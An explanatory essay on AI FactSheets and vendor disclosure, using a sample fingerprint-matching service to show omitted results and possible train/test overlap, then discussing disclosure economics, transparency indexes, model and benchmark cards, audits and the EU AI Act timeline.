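Arnold and colleagues' imaginary supplier, Raj Kumar Biometrics Services, serves companies that make access systems for places such as call centres. A worker enters an identification number and puts a finger on a sensor, and the service returns a 1 if the print matches the one on file.

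Making a fingerprint system stricter keeps out more strangers but also locks out more genuine users. The company tested its service on FVC2002 DB1, a public collection of fingerprints, and listed several standard measures of this trade-off.

| Measure | How strict the system is | Genuine users locked out |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | It makes both mistakes equally often | 3.7% |
| FMR100 | It lets in 1% of strangers | 6.0% |
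| FMR1000 | It lets in 0.1% of strangers | No result given |
| ZeroFMR | It lets in no strangers | 12.4% |

The company says it used FMR1000 as a measure but leaves out the result. A reader can work out that the figure lies between 6.0 and 12.4 per cent, because a stricter setting cannot lock out fewer people. That is a wide range for a bank that wants to know how often the system will lock out its staff. The authors may have forgotten the number, since they wrote the sample as an illustration and expected real suppliers to give much more detail. But real suppliers also leave out results, and 18 of the 39 GovAI forms mentioned a performance measure without giving a score.

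No outsider has tested the service. The company says anyone could do so through the interface its customers use, but this is only partly true because the interface returns just a yes or a no. A tester could measure mistakes only at the strictness the company had chosen, so she could reproduce at most one of the error rates in the table.

A more serious problem is that the company also trained its models on FVC2002. It says it tested them on "held-out" images, meaning images it had not used for training. If some of those images were in the training data after all, the models would do well partly because they had been trained on them. An outsider who repeated the test on the same images would get the same inflated score, and would need new fingerprints to find the mistake.

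The answers on bias are easy to misread. The company tested the service on its own employees and other office workers in its building, who varied in age, sex and skin tone, and saw no systematic differences. Elsewhere it says that the service works less well for children and for people who have done manual labour. Both statements can be true, because few manual workers work in an office building. But a factory owner who read only the fairness section would be misled. Even if she read everything carefully, she could not tell how much worse the service would work for her workers, because the company gives no error rates for any group.

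The company answers "Proprietary" when asked how it monitors the service for falling performance and how it trained the models. It makes spot checks at customers' sites every quarter but keeps the trend in the results confidential.

The company did mention manual workers. If it had deleted those sentences, the rest of the FactSheet would still have been true. This kind of selective disclosure, reporting favourable facts and leaving out unfavourable ones, is harder to catch than a lie. IBM's own developers had been uneasy about recording facts that made their models look bad.

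### When silence pays

Suppose three services are worth 90, 60 and 30 to a buyer who cannot tell them apart. She will pay the average, 60, for any of them. If the best service costs more than 60 to run, its supplier will withdraw it, and the average value of the remaining two will fall to 45. This is the "market for lemons" that Arnold and colleagues hoped FactSheets would prevent.

Now suppose suppliers can publish claims for free and buyers can check them. The supplier of the best service publishes and gets 90. Buyers then know that a silent supplier's service is worth either 60 or 30, so they offer 45. The middle supplier can get 60 by publishing, so it does. Only the worst supplier is still silent, and buyers can infer that its service is worth 30. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. It is probably the best theoretical case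 for voluntary FactSheets, because buyers learn every supplier's quality without a law requiring disclosure.

This result depends on buyers being able to check the claims. If they can't, all three suppliers will say 90, and buyers will ignore the claims and pay 60 as before.

Whether buyers can infer a service's quality from its supplier's silence depends partly on the cost of publishing. Suppose three services are worth 90, 60 and 30, buyers offer the average value of the silent ones, and a checkable FactSheet costs 20 to produce. The best supplier publishes because it keeps 70, instead of the 60 it would get if all three stayed silent. Buyers then offer 45 for a silent service. The middle supplier would keep only 40 if it published, so it stays silent, and buyers can't distinguish its service from the worst one.

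| Situation | Best supplier keeps | Middle supplier keeps | Worst supplier keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No FactSheets | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Checkable and free | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Impossible to check | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Checkable, at a cost of 20 | 70 | 45 | 45 |

In this example, the middle supplier would publish only if the cost fell below 15. Automation could therefore lead more suppliers to publish by making FactSheets cheaper, but that would achieve nothing if buyers still couldn't check them.

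The argument also assumes that buyers know the supplier has a result to disclose. A supplier that says nothing about bias may be hiding a bad result or may never have tested for it. Buyers who can't tell which will punish silence less, so a supplier with a bad result can pass as one that never tested.

### What companies disclose

Real companies don't behave as they would if disclosure were free and checkable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose AI models on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, testing and effects on society. The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. If buyers assumed the worst about silent companies, the low scorers would have had a strong reason to disclose more. Wan and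 colleagues concluded that the scores mostly reflected how much each company prioritized transparency, and they did not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the weakest subjects.

Arnold and colleagues expected business customers to ask for FactSheets, and the index offers some support for their faith in those customers. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, including IBM, scored considerably higher than those that sell to consumers or to both.

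IBM's score of 95 per cent reflects whether it disclosed enough about each subject, not whether its disclosures are true or its model is good. The researchers relied partly on reports that IBM and other companies wrote about themselves, so a company that invented a test result could get the same credit as one that honestly reported a poor result. Wan and colleagues also found that companies often gave outsiders too little detail to reproduce their tests. None of the 13 companies, including IBM, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data. A careful reader would have doubts about the same overlap in the fingerprint service.

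Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that developers can download and modify. All but two had a model card. But the number of safety-related terms in a card was almost unrelated to the model's popularity, so users don't seem to reward developers for writing more about safety. This is weak evidence about FactSheets, because counting terms is a crude way to measure documentation and people who download a free model may be less careful than a company buying a service. Earlier research on the reuse of models, which Chae and colleagues cite, is more worrying because it found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and the performance independent users got.

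Chae and colleagues also accept the objection that developers have an incentive to flatter themselves, but reply that selective disclosure would be harder to sustain if a model card had to agree with the model's licence and acceptable use policy. This is not very convincing, because a licence covers what users may do with a model and can agree with a card that leaves out a bad test result. Their other suggestions, which include outside audits, checks by the websites that host models and tests run by the community, would do more to address the problem.

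Few developers seem to use audits so far. Puhlfürß found that only one of ten model cards reported an audit, and suggested that developers may see the cards merely as marketing. The FactSheet template asks suppliers to list any tests by third parties, but they can answer "No", as in both of the paper's sample FactSheets.

### Tests that buyers can repeat

Arnold and colleagues knew that a supplier might choose test conditions "which present the service in a favorable light". They proposed standardising the measures and conditions so that suppliers could not choose their own. If the definitions were precise enough, customers could reproduce the results themselves, and the industry could avoid what they called "the onerous requirement of third-party testing". In the example with three services, this would let anyone check the suppliers' claims, which nobody can do at present.

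But the same paper says many business customers lack the expertise to evaluate AI services. Even a simple test can be demanding. To be 95 per cent confident that a fingerprint system lets in fewer than one stranger in 1,000, a buyer would need about 3,000 independent attempts by strangers with no false matches. A large lock manufacturer could arrange that, but a small call centre probably couldn't.

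One capable customer or university team could repeat the test and publish the result so that other buyers don't have to, and a supplier that expected this would be more careful about what it claimed. This works only if the supplier gives outsiders access. The paper's other sample FactSheet, for a service that finds trending topics on social media, lets customers check its past predictions for any topic they like. People who aren't customers get only the data that the company releases once a year on that year's popular topics.

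A score that anyone can reproduce may still measure the wrong thing. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024), which Hind co-wrote, addresses this problem by proposing a standard document for the benchmarks used to test language models. A benchmark combines test data with a way of scoring the answers and rules for processing them. Its card states what the benchmark is meant to measure, how to calculate and interpret the score, and which uses would be misleading. The sample card for BBQ, a benchmark for social bias in answering questions, warns that the benchmark covers only certain kinds of bias and is limited to US English. A buyer in India could see that a good BBQ score is little evidence of how a model treats different castes.

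Sokol and colleagues used a language model to draft 100 cards from the papers that introduced the benchmarks. They showed an example to ten people who had evaluated AI models, and most thought cards like it would help them choose and understand benchmarks. They also asked the benchmarks' creators to check the drafts, and 10 of the 25 who replied said everything was correct or needed only minor clarification. The researchers took the replies as largely confirming the cards' accuracy, but most of the drafts seem to have needed more than minor changes. The creators corrected details such as a dataset's size and a method's description, errors that a buyer would have had little chance of spotting.

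*Auto-BenchmarkCard* (2025) describes software that checks a draft card by breaking it into single statements and comparing each with the source material. A person or a language model can then correct the parts it flags. A similar tool might catch a FactSheet that contradicted the supplier's own records, but it would not catch errors in the records themselves.

Hind described existing benchmark documentation as "ad hoc and often incomplete" in the Lucy Family Institute's *University of Notre Dame and IBM Research build tools for AI governance*. IBM has since added BenchmarkCards to Risk Atlas Nexus, its open-source toolkit for AI governance. The cards help a buyer judge whether a supplier chose a suitable test, but the buyer still has to trust that the supplier ran it properly. The cards are also voluntary, and Sokol and colleagues acknowledged that their adoption would depend on the research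 community's habits.

### Records that nobody can erase

Suppliers may add results to a FactSheet but never remove them, so if the service performs badly, the customer can prove what the supplier claimed when she bought it. Arnold and colleagues also imagined software posting FactSheets automatically to a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter.

But a permanent record can still contain false statements. A supplier could also run a test ten times and record only the best score, unless its testing software posted every result automatically. Even then, buyers would need to see the results. The fingerprint company plans to release a new FactSheet with its next version but keeps the trend in its spot checks confidential, so its customers would miss much of the history a permanent record is supposed to give them.

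### Outside checks

Hind and colleagues ended their 2019 study of FactSheet writers by asking whether companies' own reports were enough, or whether standards bodies or independent certifiers should produce or validate them. They left the question open, noting that the European Union was looking into it and American states were beginning to propose laws.

Hind and his colleagues found a stricter system in financial services. Experts they interviewed said that companies there often have people other than a model's developers write its documentation, which can run to about 100 pages, for regulators whose criteria are known. The writers still work for the company, but they have less reason than the developers to defend the model, and a regulator reads what they write.

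An independent laboratory could solve most of the problems with the fingerprint FactSheet. It could collect new fingerprints, include plenty of manual workers and report the missing FMR1000 result. It could also inspect the training data under a confidentiality agreement, so the company would not have to show its secrets to competitors.

Outside checks cost money, however. If the suppliers of the three services in the earlier example can choose whether to buy a credible test that costs 20, only the best supplier buys it.

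The checker may also have reasons to be lenient. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings, although Arnold and colleagues described the rating agencies as independent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the big agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later failed. An AI auditor who depends on a few large clients would be in a similar position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends borrowing safeguards from finance and other industries, such as public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to a client, and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit. It also notes that many experts on the most advanced AI own shares in the companies that make it, so qualified people with no stake in the result could be hard to find. These conflicts of interest are good reasons to regulate auditors,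 but they don't make a supplier's own word more reliable, since the supplier has an even larger stake.

The EU's AI Act relies on outside assessment even less than Arnold and colleagues did in their cautious forecast about certification. Suppliers of most systems on its list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring, will assess their own systems and sign a declaration of conformity. Arnold and colleagues proposed much the same thing, but the Act will make it a legal requirement. Some biometric systems will need an outside assessor if the supplier has not fully applied official standards, and AI in products such as medical devices will follow the rules for those products, which often require one. The rules start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last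 updated in October 2026. Legislators postponed them partly because the standards were late, and only one standard had appeared by October 2026. In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The promise is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place.
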